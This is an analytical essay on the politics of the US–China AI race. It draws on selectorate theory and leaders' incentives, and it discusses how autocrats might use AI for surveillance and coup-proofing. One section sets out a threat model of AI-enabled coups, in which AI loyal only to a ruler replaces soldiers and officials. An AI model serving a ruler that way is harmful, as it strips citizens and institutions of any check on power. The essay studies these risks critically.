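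Much of the money spent on AI doesn't come from the government. Transformer reports that American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. The US defence department requested $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, though that was more than double its request three years earlier. In the effort model, R is money the ruler could have given to supporters. A president who encourages private companies to spend their own money gives up little, so even a president with a very small coalition might choose the same policy.

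### Voters, the president or the companies?

In the theory, American voters are the people a president must satisfy. If they decided AI policy, the government would probably be more cautious than it is, because majorities in most of the polls described earlier preferred safety or a slower pace to staying ahead of China.

Voters seem to influence candidates. Superville and Tang describe AI as a major issue in the 2026 elections, in which both Republicans and Democrats distanced themselves from data centres. Trump, who can't be elected again, continued to support data centres. Even a president who could be re-elected would face voters who care about many other things. A voter who wants slower AI development may still vote for a candidate who promises to race because they like the candidate's tax policy.

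Technology companies have more concentrated interests. Transformer's article describes how they have used competition with China to argue for military contracts, more data centres and lighter regulation. It draws on a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, one of whom wrote the article. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could put American firms behind Chinese ones. In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that opposed a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful AI models. The website included a warning that the bill would let China take the lead.

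The companies also have ties to the people in office. Transformer reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and others each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. The investor Peter Thiel gave $15 million to support JD Vance, now the vice president, in his 2022 Senate race. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that has raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour AI development. In selectorate terms, these donors look more like members of a small coalition than ordinary voters do.

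In the introduction to a collection of essays on technology billionaires, Atal goes further and calls them "quasi-sovereign actors" that can bypass state authority. That description fits their control of satellites and cloud computing better than it fits AI policy, where they still compete for the government's favour and often want different things. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on chip exports to China, while the chipmaker Nvidia calls such controls misguided. According to Transformer, President Biden's administration largely followed Anthropic's view, and Trump's is closer to Nvidia's. Both administrations accepted that there was a race. This suggests that companies helped persuade the government to compete, but that presidents chose which companies to listen to.

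Events in September 2026 were a rare test of who decides when the president disagrees with both the public and leading AI companies. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that on a Saturday the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed a coordinated slowdown. More than 1,000 AI researchers had recently signed a statement in favour of one. The next day, Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings about AI and said that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

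If these companies had controlled the policy, Trump would probably have been more welcoming. But the episode doesn't prove that the president decides alone. Other companies had different interests, and Rendall and colleagues quote Zuckerberg's call that August for measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The four executives may also have found it easy to support a slowdown that required their competitors to join, and each could still prefer to race if the others did.

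On this evidence, the president has the most influence over whether the government restrains the race, but the companies strongly affect what he believes about the race. They know more than officials about how capable their systems are, and many profit if the government thinks the race is close and winnable. Transformer recounts that in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a huge AGI project and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Reiter's concern about civilians who depend on generals for military advice applies even more strongly to officials who depend on AI companies, because the companies may also be asking for money.

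### What the United States is doing

American policy in late 2026 fits the prediction about effort better than the one about selectivity. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that too much regulation could lose it. Superville and Tang report that in September Trump said the United States was leading and that "whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no details. A leader who thinks victory is likely, immensely valuable and dependent on continued effort should try hard.

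The 2025 action plan has the same emphasis. Transformer reports that it called for fewer regulations, faster construction of AI infrastructure and more government purchases of AI, especially by the defence department, and that it discouraged states from making their own AI laws. An official commission had gone further in 2024 when, as Rendall and colleagues note, it recommended a government programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb.

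These policies don't prove the theory's explanation, however. In the theory, leaders of large coalitions try hard because victory benefits the public, and they forgo rewarding their supporters to achieve it. But much of the American effort has rewarded companies close to the government with contracts, construction permits and lighter regulation. Arena and Nicoletti's argument about club goods would explain this at least as well.

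Export controls could help to separate the explanations, because they require some companies to give up sales for the sake of the national lead. A president trying to win for the public's benefit should be willing to impose that cost, so the Trump administration's reluctance to tighten the controls might suggest that it puts companies' profits first. But Sacks argues that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. If he is right, selling the chips is itself a way to win, and we cannot infer the motive from the policy.

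The government shows less sign of avoiding contests it may lose. Reiter found that the opposition and the public supported the decision to fight in each war he examined, whereas majorities of both Democrats and Republicans now think AI is developing too quickly. Officials believe they are ahead, so the government has not had to face poor odds. It may still prove selective if that belief changes.

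One early episode suggests otherwise. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that made China look much closer to the United States than many Americans had assumed. If leaders were highly selective about which contests they entered, they should then have found a settlement more attractive. Transformer reports that the release led instead to new calls for deregulation, and Sacks cited the model as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order on AI. People in Washington seem to have concluded from the narrower lead that they needed to try harder, perhaps because they still expected to win.

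## How do a leader's age and hold on office affect the appetite for risk?

An elected leader who would probably lose office after a defeat has a good reason to avoid contests they might lose. That reason disappears if the leader expects to lose office anyway.

### Gambling for survival

In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) explain why a leader already heading for removal has little to lose from a risky move, such as starting a war or prolonging a losing one. Voters can remove a leader for bad results, but they cannot punish the leader further if the results get worse. An unexpected success might keep the leader in office, while the country bears the losses if the move fails.

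If a leader cares only about office, which victory would secure and defeat would end, the break-even probability of victory equals the leader's chance of keeping office under a settlement. A leader with a 90% chance of keeping office is about as cautious as the citizens in the example of a thousandfold expansion, who wanted a 91% chance of victory, but one with a 10% chance of keeping office would gamble on an 11% chance of victory.

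A leader's appetite for risk also depends on what happens after losing office. Fear of prison makes a leader cautious only when a settlement is a way to avoid it. Suppose that office is worth 1, a quiet retirement 0 and prison −1, and that the leader has a 10% chance of staying in office after a settlement. If all former leaders retire quietly, the threshold is 0.10. If only defeated leaders go to prison, it rises to 0.55. If every leader who loses office goes to prison, including those who lose it after a settlement, the threshold is 0.10 again.

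Goemans argues in *War and Punishment* (2000) that Germany's rulers in the First World War expected to lose power, and perhaps much more, after even a moderate defeat, so they held out for a victory big enough to save the regime. Their war aims grew as their prospects worsened.

Gambles of this kind may be uncommon, at least when it comes to starting a conflict. In *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders at greater risk of losing office were less likely to start an international crisis. In *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (2025), Valenzuela Correa and Smith studied 105 democracies from 1945 to 2014 and found no robust link between an approaching election and involvement in military disputes. They point out that leaders who are about to lose may gamble while those who expect to win hold back, so an average over both groups could hide the gambling.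 Among the earlier studies they review, Gaubatz found that wars were more common early in an electoral term, whereas Russett found that American presidents were more likely to use force in election years.

An AI race is unlikely to save a president who faces a vote in six months, because nobody could achieve dominance in time. The danger is greater once a race is well under way, because a government that has staked its reputation on winning may press on as its chances fade rather than admit a failure that would bring it down. But uncertainty is what attracts a desperate leader, so a leader in trouble could also gamble on peace. A surprise treaty with a rival, like a war, might save or end the leader's career.

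### How leaders fare after a defeat

Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, found that a democratic leader's time in office depends relatively little on how a war turns out, and that democratic leaders fare relatively well after they leave. Autocrats have more to fear, because those who lose power may face exile, prison or death. Selectorate theory reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that defeat mainly threatens leaders with large coalitions.

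Voters in democracies remove leaders for many reasons, even leaders who have won a war. George H. W. Bush won the Gulf War in 1991 but lost the presidential election the following year, while Saddam Hussein, who lost the war, stayed in power until 2003.

Debs and Goemans conclude that democrats are better than autocrats at avoiding war, even if autocrats suffer more from defeat, because a poor settlement can also bring a leader down. A democrat who makes concessions risks losing office, but an autocrat may also be risking prison.

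In an invented example, a democrat and an autocrat each value office at 10 and the spoils of victory at 1. If they lose office, the democrat retires, which is worth 0, and the autocrat goes to prison, which is worth −10.

| | Democrat | Autocrat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of keeping office after an even settlement | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Chance after a settlement that looks like a concession | 0.68 | 0.70 |
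| Chance after victory | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Chance after defeat | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Break-even probability if the settlement is even | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Break-even probability if it looks like a concession | 0.32 | 0.25 |

The autocrat is much more cautious than the other leader when the alternative to taking a risk is an even settlement, but slightly bolder when that settlement looks like a concession. An AI agreement that divides the gains fairly could therefore fail if it humiliates an autocrat in front of rivals at home.

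Croco and Weeks (2016) explain part of the disagreement over which leaders suffer from defeat. In *War Outcomes and Leader Tenure*, they argue that a lost war endangers mainly leaders who share responsibility for it and whom someone at home can remove. The British prime minister Anthony Eden met both conditions after the Suez Crisis of 1956 and resigned. Hussein was responsible for invading Kuwait, but after the defeat his core supporters stayed loyal and crushed the uprisings against him.

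Responsibility for an AI race is harder to assign when several governments have run it in turn. An American president who inherited the race from the other party could abandon it and blame a predecessor, but a ruler who has been in charge from the beginning has no predecessor to blame.

### New and established autocrats

Hussein had been in power for about a decade when he invaded Kuwait. Valenzuela Correa and Smith argue that the timing was typical, because autocrats can take more risk the longer they stay in power.

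Their model adds a learning process to selectorate theory. A new ruler doesn't yet know which supporters to trust, and gradually replaces those who prove unsuitable. Those who remain become surer of their places, so the ruler's promises of future rewards are worth more to them and they have more reason to stay loyal. The same learning happens in a democracy, but it matters less because each supporter's private reward is small.

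Suppose the ruler identifies half of the unsuitable supporters in each period. In a country with a selectorate of 1,000 and a winning coalition of 10, the model's formula gives a supporter just over a 50% chance of keeping a place in the coalition in the first period, and a 96% chance after ten periods. If the budget is 1,000 and each unit of non-excludable goods costs 100, the established ruler is then worth 4.11 more to a supporter than a newcomer. In a democracy with a coalition of 501, the same calculation gives an advantage of only 0.13.

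The following table adds these advantages to an initial lead of 1 over any challenger. As in the model, luck also affects whether a leader survives, with a standard deviation of 1 in quiet times and 2 during a dispute. A dispute leaves supporters 0.2 worse off on average.

| Leader | Lead over a challenger | Chance of survival without a dispute | Chance of survival with a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
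| New leader of either kind | 1.00 | 84% | 66% |
| Democrat after ten periods | 1.13 | 87% | 68% |
| Autocrat after ten periods | 5.11 | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| Leader about to fall | −1.50 | 7% | 20% |

Starting a dispute barely reduces an established autocrat's chances of staying in office, and it improves the chances of a leader who is about to fall. For all other leaders, it reduces those chances substantially. The model's autocrat still needs a personal reason to start a dispute, while the falling leader would start one unless they had a strong personal objection.

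Valenzuela Correa and Smith tested the model on monthly records of leaders in 178 countries from 1840 to 2014. Democratic and non-democratic leaders started disputes at similar rates when they first took office. The published coefficients imply that after ten years, a non-democratic leader was roughly 40% more likely to start a dispute in a given month than at the outset, and a democratic leader about a quarter less likely. The chance of starting a dispute that turned violent rose by about two-thirds for non-democrats over the same period and fell by more than 40% for democrats.

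By the same coefficients, the risk peaks after about eleven years in office, and roughly half of the increase has gone by the twentieth year. This fits Daehee Bak's argument that an autocrat's rule passes through an early struggle for power, a period of consolidation and a decline, with conflict most likely during consolidation.

Another possible explanation for these results is that autocrats who last ten years were bolder or better placed from the beginning than those who fell early. Comparing leaders within the same country removes some differences between countries, but not this difference between leaders. When the researchers allowed for permanent differences between countries and for differences between years, the increase among non-democrats remained statistically significant, but the decrease among democrats did not. They tested only how often leaders start disputes or become the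 target of them, not whether established autocrats are safer after a defeat, which is the model's explanation for their boldness.

Other evidence suggests that democratic leaders are most likely to start military conflicts early in office. *Is There a War Party?* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2019) compared countries where the challenger party's presidential candidate narrowly won with countries where that candidate narrowly lost. Countries were much more likely to start military disputes after the challenger party's candidate won, particularly in the first year of the term. Valenzuela Correa and Smith suggest this may be because leaders deal first with the issues they care about most. If so, a new president with strong views on AI would act on them quickly.

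The model predicts that established autocrats will put less effort into the disputes they start, although the spoils of AI dominance could again reverse that prediction. Security at home also need not make a ruler aggressive. A ruler who can survive a lost war can probably also survive an unpopular settlement, so the choice between fighting and settling depends more on the ruler's private gains from dominance.

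### Are older leaders more warlike?

Long-serving autocrats tend to be old, so the effects of tenure and age are easy to confuse. Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005), in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, studied age across more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002. Older leaders were generally more likely to start military disputes and to escalate them. The effect was largest in regimes between democracy and autocracy. In personalist regimes, where one leader rules without effective checks from party or army, the relative risk of conflict instead fell as the leader aged.

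Countries may choose older leaders when they expect trouble, so this pattern does not prove that ageing makes most leaders more aggressive. Spisak (2012), in *The General Age of Leadership*, found that people preferred leaders with older faces during conflict between groups, and that changing the apparent age of American presidential candidates could change which one people chose. If voters behave this way in real elections, an approaching war could put an older leader in office, and the leader's age would then look like a cause of the war.

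Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024), in *Leader age and international conflict*, studied close elections between candidates of very different ages. Chance largely decides who wins a nearly tied vote, so the countries that end up with older leaders should otherwise resemble those that end up with younger ones. Countries where the older candidate narrowly won were much less likely to engage in military conflict. The estimated effect was larger in well-established democracies, and in presidential systems where the president's party also controlled the legislature.

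That is better evidence about elected leaders than the earlier correlation, though it still doesn't isolate age. *Seeing Like a District* examines the limits of using close elections to study leaders' characteristics. Even if chance decides who wins, the two candidates may differ in more than age. The older one may also have more experience, belong to a different party or have a different military record, and any of these could explain the result. The evidence also comes only from democracies, so it can't confirm or overturn the finding about personalist rulers.

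Age could either increase or reduce a leader's appetite for risk. Most research on ordinary people suggests that they become calmer as they age. Bertoli and colleagues cite studies showing that aggression declines throughout adult life, particularly in men, and that crime keeps falling between people's forties and fifties and their sixties and seventies. Experience may also make leaders calmer, although this depends on the kind of experience. In *How Prior Military Experience Influences The Future Militarized Behavior Of Leaders*, Horowitz and Stam (2012) argue that early experiences, especially military service, affect how leaders judge the use of force.

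An old leader could be bolder, because someone with ten years to live will not see most of the long-term costs of a mistake. But that person won't see most of the benefits of a distant victory either. If dominance would take 25 years to achieve, a ruler of 75 would gain little from it except a place in history. A ruler who badly wants that place may hurry, because there is little time left to earn it.

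Age also affects how secure an autocrat is. *Alternation through Death* (2018) found, in data on 160 countries from 1960 to 2008, that violent rebellion became less likely as a dictator grew older. Its explanation is that opponents can wait if they expect the dictator to die soon. An elderly dictator should therefore have less need to take risks to stay in power, and less to fear at home if a risky policy fails.

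Individual cases can support almost any of these explanations. Emperor Franz Josef of Austria was 23 when he broke with Russia during the Crimean War, against the strong advice of the 80-year-old statesman Metternich. Bertoli and colleagues cite this as an example of youthful rashness. But Franz Josef was 83 and still emperor when Austria-Hungary went to war in 1914.

Age cannot explain much of the difference between today's main rivals. In September 2025, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin were both 72, and Donald Trump was 79.

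### What would extra years of life be worth?

AI could give old rulers a new reason to take risks if it led to treatments that slowed or reversed ageing. Suppose someone who expects to live T more years can gain X extra years by accepting a risk r of immediate death. Accepting gives (1 − r)(T + X) years on average, which is more than T if r is below X/(T + X). For an extra 20 years, someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67%, compared with 33% for someone with 40 years left.

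In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He considers only the interests of people alive now. Without superintelligence, they live another 40 years on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. On those figures, launching superintelligence would increase life expectancy even if the chance that it immediately killed everyone were nearly 97%.

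The answer is much less extreme if people value each further year of life less than the one before, or value distant years less than near ones. Bostrom models the first with an elasticity of 0.26, a typical value in health economics, and the second with a medium discount rate of 3% a year. The table applies each adjustment separately to simple versions of the choice.

| Years left without treatment | Highest acceptable risk for 20 more years | The same, if extra years are worth less and less | Highest acceptable risk for a life expectancy of 1,400 years | The same, with future years discounted at 3% |
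|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.44 |

When the gain is more than a thousand years and isn't discounted, almost any risk is acceptable and age hardly matters. In the other columns, the old accept far more risk than the young. But these results depend heavily on how people value years of life. If they valued those years the way Bernoulli thought they valued money, they would refuse any risk of immediate death, just as they would refuse any bet that could lose them their entire fortune.

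Old and young people would also disagree about delay. Suppose a five-year pause would reduce the risk that superintelligence kills everyone from 30% to 10%. Launching it now gives everyone a 70% chance of living to benefit. With a constant death rate, someone who expects to live 10 more years has a 39% chance of dying during the pause, so waiting lowers their chance of benefiting to 55%. Someone who expects to live 40 more years has only a 12% chance of dying during the pause, so waiting raises their chance to 79%. The older person should therefore prefer to launch now and the younger one to wait, even though they agree about every risk.

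Bostrom draws the same contrast between old and young, but adds that people who are poor or miserable should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. Rulers are usually old, which gives them a reason to hurry, but also comfortable, which gives them a reason to wait. An old ruler may also prefer to wait for the sake of others, such as a grandchild.

In most of the cases he models, Bostrom finds that the best delay is short, from months to a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full use. His analysis leaves out the interests of future generations, and he says it does not by itself support any particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls such arguments for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries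 that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, so having fewer years left to live doesn't necessarily make people keener to take the risk.

The main limitation of this argument is that it gives a ruler a reason to want AI soon, but not a reason to win the race for it. A treatment for ageing would extend a ruler's life whichever country discovered it, provided that the ruler could get it. A settlement that shared medical research might even produce the treatment sooner. An old ruler might object to a settlement that slowed AI down for decades, or might race for fear that a victorious rival would withhold the treatment. Negotiators could address both the pace of development and access to the treatment without giving anyone dominance.

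### Xi and Putin on living to 150

There is some evidence that Xi and Putin have at least thought about living longer. On 3 September 2025, a microphone picked them up discussing organ transplants and immortality as they walked with North Korea's Kim Jong Un to watch a military parade in Beijing. According to Oman Observer's *Hot mic picks up Putin and Xi discussing organ transplants and immortality* (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster carried the conversation on a livestream it provided to other media.

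To Vima's *Xi and Putin caught on video discussing immortality* (2025) gives the fullest wording of the conversation. Xi said people used to live until 70, but now "at 70 you are still a child". Putin replied through a translator that continual organ transplants could make people younger and younger, perhaps even immortal. Xi also mentioned the possibility of living to 150.

Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) pointed out that repeatedly replacing one organ is unlikely to help, because ageing affects the whole body. It is also hard to tell how serious the two men were. Troianovski and Buckley, in *In a hot mic moment, Xi and Putin muse about organ transplants*, described the exchange as small talk and banter, of which the microphone caught only fragments.

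Those fragments cannot show that either man expects to receive such treatment or would risk his own life or anyone else's to get it. Putin was talking about transplants, and nothing in the reported remarks connects longer life with AI. Many people in their seventies take an interest in living longer without changing their views on foreign policy.

A ruler who sincerely believes in much longer lives could become more careful. A 72-year-old who expects ordinary medical progress to carry him to 150 has 78 years to lose. By the simple formula, he should accept a risk of only 0.20 to gain another 20 years, compared with 0.67 if he expected to die at 82. Bostrom similarly argues that if people could look forward to much longer lives without superintelligence, they could reasonably wait far longer for it to become safe.

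## Do rulers want AI to protect themselves at home?

The soldiers, police and officials who keep rulers in power can also remove them. In an interview with the Human Rights Foundation, the political scientist Steven Feldstein says that from the end of the Second World War to the late 1980s, autocrats most often lost power through coups by insiders.

If AI could make a ruler safe from insiders, that safety would be a large private gain. But it would encourage a race for dominance only if the ruler had to race, or win, to get it.

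### Loyalty or competence

Rulers have long used coup-proofing, measures that stop soldiers and insiders from removing them. They may divide the army into rival forces, move commanders before they build a following, or hire foreigners with no local allies. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, gives the example of the Varangian Guard, foreigners who protected the Byzantine emperors. He also reports that in 2011 the crown prince of Abu Dhabi paid half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down revolts.

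Rulers also promote people for loyalty instead of ability, because a general who can win wars is also well placed to lead a coup. This can weaken the army. Stalin had three of the Soviet Union's five marshals killed between 1937 and 1939, along with many lower-ranking officers, and the Red Army then fought badly against Finland.

The following invented example shows why a ruler might accept that cost. The figures are yearly chances that the ruler loses power.

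| General | Foreign enemy topples the ruler | General topples the ruler | Total | Total if AI monitoring prevents three-quarters of coups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able | 2% | 8% | 10% | 4% |
| Mediocre | 6% | 1% | 7% | 6.25% |

Without monitoring, the ruler is safer with the mediocre general, although the country is three times as likely to be conquered. Once monitoring prevents more than about 43% of coups, the ruler does better with the able general. Citizens would then be safer from invasion, but their ruler would also be hard to remove.

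### Watching subordinates and replacing them

Gunitsky describes two ways AI could free autocrats from this trade-off. They could watch their subordinates more closely or replace them with machines.

China has tried the first. Gunitsky reports that a system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Although the system could find disloyal or corrupt officials, local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under collective pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

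Elected leaders could use such tools too. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power partly because politicians cannot see everything they do or think. Governments now hold more data on their staff, and AI can combine records once kept in separate systems. An illiberal leader could therefore identify and punish large numbers of officials considered disloyal.

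Russian state media has begun to replace people with AI on a small scale. In March 2022, Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at a Russian state television channel, interrupted the evening news with a sign against the war in Ukraine. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian network RT, has since said that some of the network's presenters are computer-generated and pointed out that the police will never search their homes. Gunitsky and Schneier's *The AI Autocrat* (2026) notes that nobody has repeated the protest on Russian television, but attributes this partly to tighter security and general fear.

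Some governments have much larger plans. According to Gunitsky, Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half or slightly more of the country's officials. In 2026, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are only announcements, and a government can automate much of its paperwork and still depend just as much on its police.

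AI could also help a ruler enforce rules that would otherwise need too many officials. China's Ethnic Unity Law, for example, forbids parents to teach children ideas that are "not conducive to" ethnic unity. *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* (Lopez and Ottinger, 2026) argues that only AI can realistically supply the labour to enforce a law that reaches so far into private life.

### Unrest and facial recognition in China

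The best-known statistical evidence that rulers buy AI for their own protection comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), a paper by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They studied whether Chinese local governments bought facial-recognition technology in response to unrest, and whether the technology reduced it.

The researchers took 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports and matched them by place and date with almost 3 million government contracts. They then compared each area with itself at calmer times, adjusting for nationwide changes. Local governments bought more facial-recognition technology in the quarter after unrest, and more high-resolution cameras to use with it.

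It is harder to tell whether these purchases reduced unrest, because governments buy most where they expect trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is outside governments' control. Weather that favours protest led to less unrest in areas that had already bought a lot of facial-recognition technology than elsewhere. This evidence is indirect, since areas that bought more may also have differed in other ways, such as how they policed protests.

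The same study found that firms produced about 49% more software products, including products for commercial customers, in the two years after winning a facial-recognition contract than before. A government that buys AI to control its citizens may therefore strengthen the country's AI industry without intending to compete with other countries.

These results concern protests by ordinary citizens, however, and a coup starts among people who already have passes to the building.

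### A ruler who needs nobody

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a much more radical possibility, in which a ruler no longer needs anyone else's consent. Soldiers, officials and workers now have a little power because each of them can refuse to cooperate with a dictator. If AI could do all of their jobs and were loyal only to the ruler, the ruler could replace any of them, including the allies who had helped bring this about.

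In selectorate terms, the winning coalition would shrink towards the ruler alone. In the earlier budget example, a ruler with a coalition of ten would gamble on a 10% chance of victory, while one with no supporters to pay would gamble on a 1% chance.

Davidson and colleagues do not think that AI would serve rulers in this way by default. Many people would want government and military AI to obey the law first. But heads of state have reasons to want personal obedience, and because they often command the armed forces, they can make a respectable case for it. It is also hard to specify what an AI should do when lawful authorities disagree. Courts, legislatures and the public may ask fewer questions in a crisis. Davidson and colleagues' argument depends on AI becoming far more capable than the systems of April 2025 and on governments putting it in charge of work that people now do.

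Military competition gives governments a reason to automate their armed forces quickly, and fear of a rival makes it easier to dismiss warnings about who will control those forces. A ruler who wants an army that cannot refuse orders at home may therefore benefit from a tense rivalry, even without winning it.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument about money in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Governments that live on oil or mineral revenue depend less on taxing productive workers, so they have less reason to educate or listen to them. Drago and Laine expect that once AI does most of the work, governments and companies will similarly get their income from AI and lose much of their incentive to invest in people.

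The comparison with oil states has limits. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. An oil state also has to hire people to guard the wells and the palace, whereas the AI that Davidson and colleagues describe would provide both the income and the guards. Several Gulf monarchies spend heavily on their citizens, though, so a population can lose its bargaining power without becoming poor.

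If a settlement guaranteed each government a share of AI-enabled wealth, that share would work much like an oil royalty, because the government would receive it whether or not its citizens cooperated. A ruler might welcome a settlement for this reason. It would keep the peace between states, but it could leave citizens less able to claim their part of the money.

### False alarms

*AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) disputes the common assumption that AI helps autocracies more than it helps democracies. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that AI cannot give rulers the control they hope for. A system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for calling someone a threat. If the threshold is low, the state punishes many innocent people and creates new opponents, but if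 it is high, real opponents escape notice. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

False alarms are a severe problem because active dissidents are rare. In their example, a system that is right 99% of the time scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It will probably catch all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police must either ignore most alerts or investigate about a thousand people for every real threat.

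Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate the problem when they say that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic, since a system that was right 99.99% of the time would flag only about 100 innocent people. They have two better reasons for expecting errors to persist. People who know they are being watched change their behaviour, for example by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, so the system keeps learning from out-of-date evidence. Officials also adjust their reports to please their superiors, reporting fewer incidents to a leader who demands stability and more threats to one who demands vigilance.

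China's pandemic controls show how such errors can become political. From 2020, a coloured health code on people's phones determined whether they could travel or enter public places. Some people received red codes by mistake and could not find out why or appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. After protests in several cities that November, the government abruptly dropped most of its restrictions, though it detained some of the protesters.

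It is hard to know how much of this failure was due to AI. The lockdowns themselves angered people, and officials in Henan misused a system that was working as designed. The government also survived.

The calibration dilemma is much less serious for a ruler who fears a coup, because such a ruler has far fewer people to watch. The second row of this table is an invented example.

| People watched | Real threats | Threats caught at 99% accuracy | Innocent people flagged |
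|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 citizens | 10 | About 10 | About 10,000 |
| 200 generals | 4 | About 4 | About 2 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is much better at dealing with known individuals than at finding unknown ones in a crowd, and a ruler knows the generals by name. But few coups have left good records for a system to learn from, and generals can be careful too. A false alarm also does more harm in a small group, because arresting two loyal generals gives the rest a new reason to plot.

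Rulers can gain some control even from a surveillance system that works poorly, as long as people believe it works. Citizens who think the state sees everything will censor themselves. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this a bluff and warn that it also misleads the ruler, because people who hide their grievances make the country look calmer than it is.

### Somebody still has to make the arrest

Lian (2026) objects in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem* that AI surveillance still depends on people to act on its alerts. A camera can identify a protester, but someone has to detain that person, and the regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey.

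Iran's government still needed people willing to shoot protesters after it adopted AI surveillance. Following the protests that began in 2022, it installed cameras with AI to find women who broke the dress code. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that many women went on breaking it, and that in January 2026 millions of people joined the largest protests since 1979. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

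Automation also creates new insiders. Gunitsky argues that a ruler who replaces officials with AI depends on the engineers who maintain it. They can influence which threats the ruler hears about, and the ruler cannot judge their work. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers digital praetorians, after the Roman guards who eventually sold the imperial throne. During a mutiny like that of the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin in 2023, engineers who favoured the challenger could delay warnings to the ruler.

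Such people are expensive because they are hard to replace. In the earlier example from selectorate theory, ten supporters drawn from 20 candidates cost a ruler five times as much as ten drawn from 1,000. Russia's treatment of its programmers fits this. Gunitsky reports that when IT specialists began to leave in 2022, the government gave them subsidised mortgages and deferments from conscription, and it later exempted them from mobilisation. Even a state that needs only a few engineers to run its systems has to keep the whole profession content, because it doesn't know in advance which ones it will need.

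Farrell and Shalizi likewise argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even AGI would not necessarily create a bureaucracy without people.

These objections are convincing for any system that relies on people for maintenance and enforcement, which includes everything rulers have used so far. They don't refute Davidson and colleagues, whose argument concerns AI that would do both itself. Gunitsky thinks AI will need human staff for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced that it would soon be fully autonomous. If that researcher is right, the engineers are a temporary problem for rulers. The years before full autonomy could be especially unstable, because a shrinking number of people would have growing power over the ruler and would know they were about to lose it.

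### Does safety at home require a lead abroad?

Rulers mostly don't need to lead in AI to use it for surveillance at home. African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* describes how governments can buy software, often with loans, to do some of the work that once required informants and police files. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that Russian investigators use AI to search video footage for suspects, although Russia is well behind the leaders in AI. Authoritarian states also trade these tools with one another, according to Dergacheva's *How Authoritarian States Are Building an International Market for Digital Surveillance* (2026). Even the Chinese Communist Party hires companies to monitor public opinion, as the Journal of Democracy article *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (2026) explains.

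A ruler who rents AI from abroad does risk being cut off by the supplier. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle will run the Emirates' largest AI data centre. Gunitsky recalls that in June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. A ruler whose police depended on such a model would want one that no foreign government could withdraw. That requires a good domestic model, but not the best in the world.

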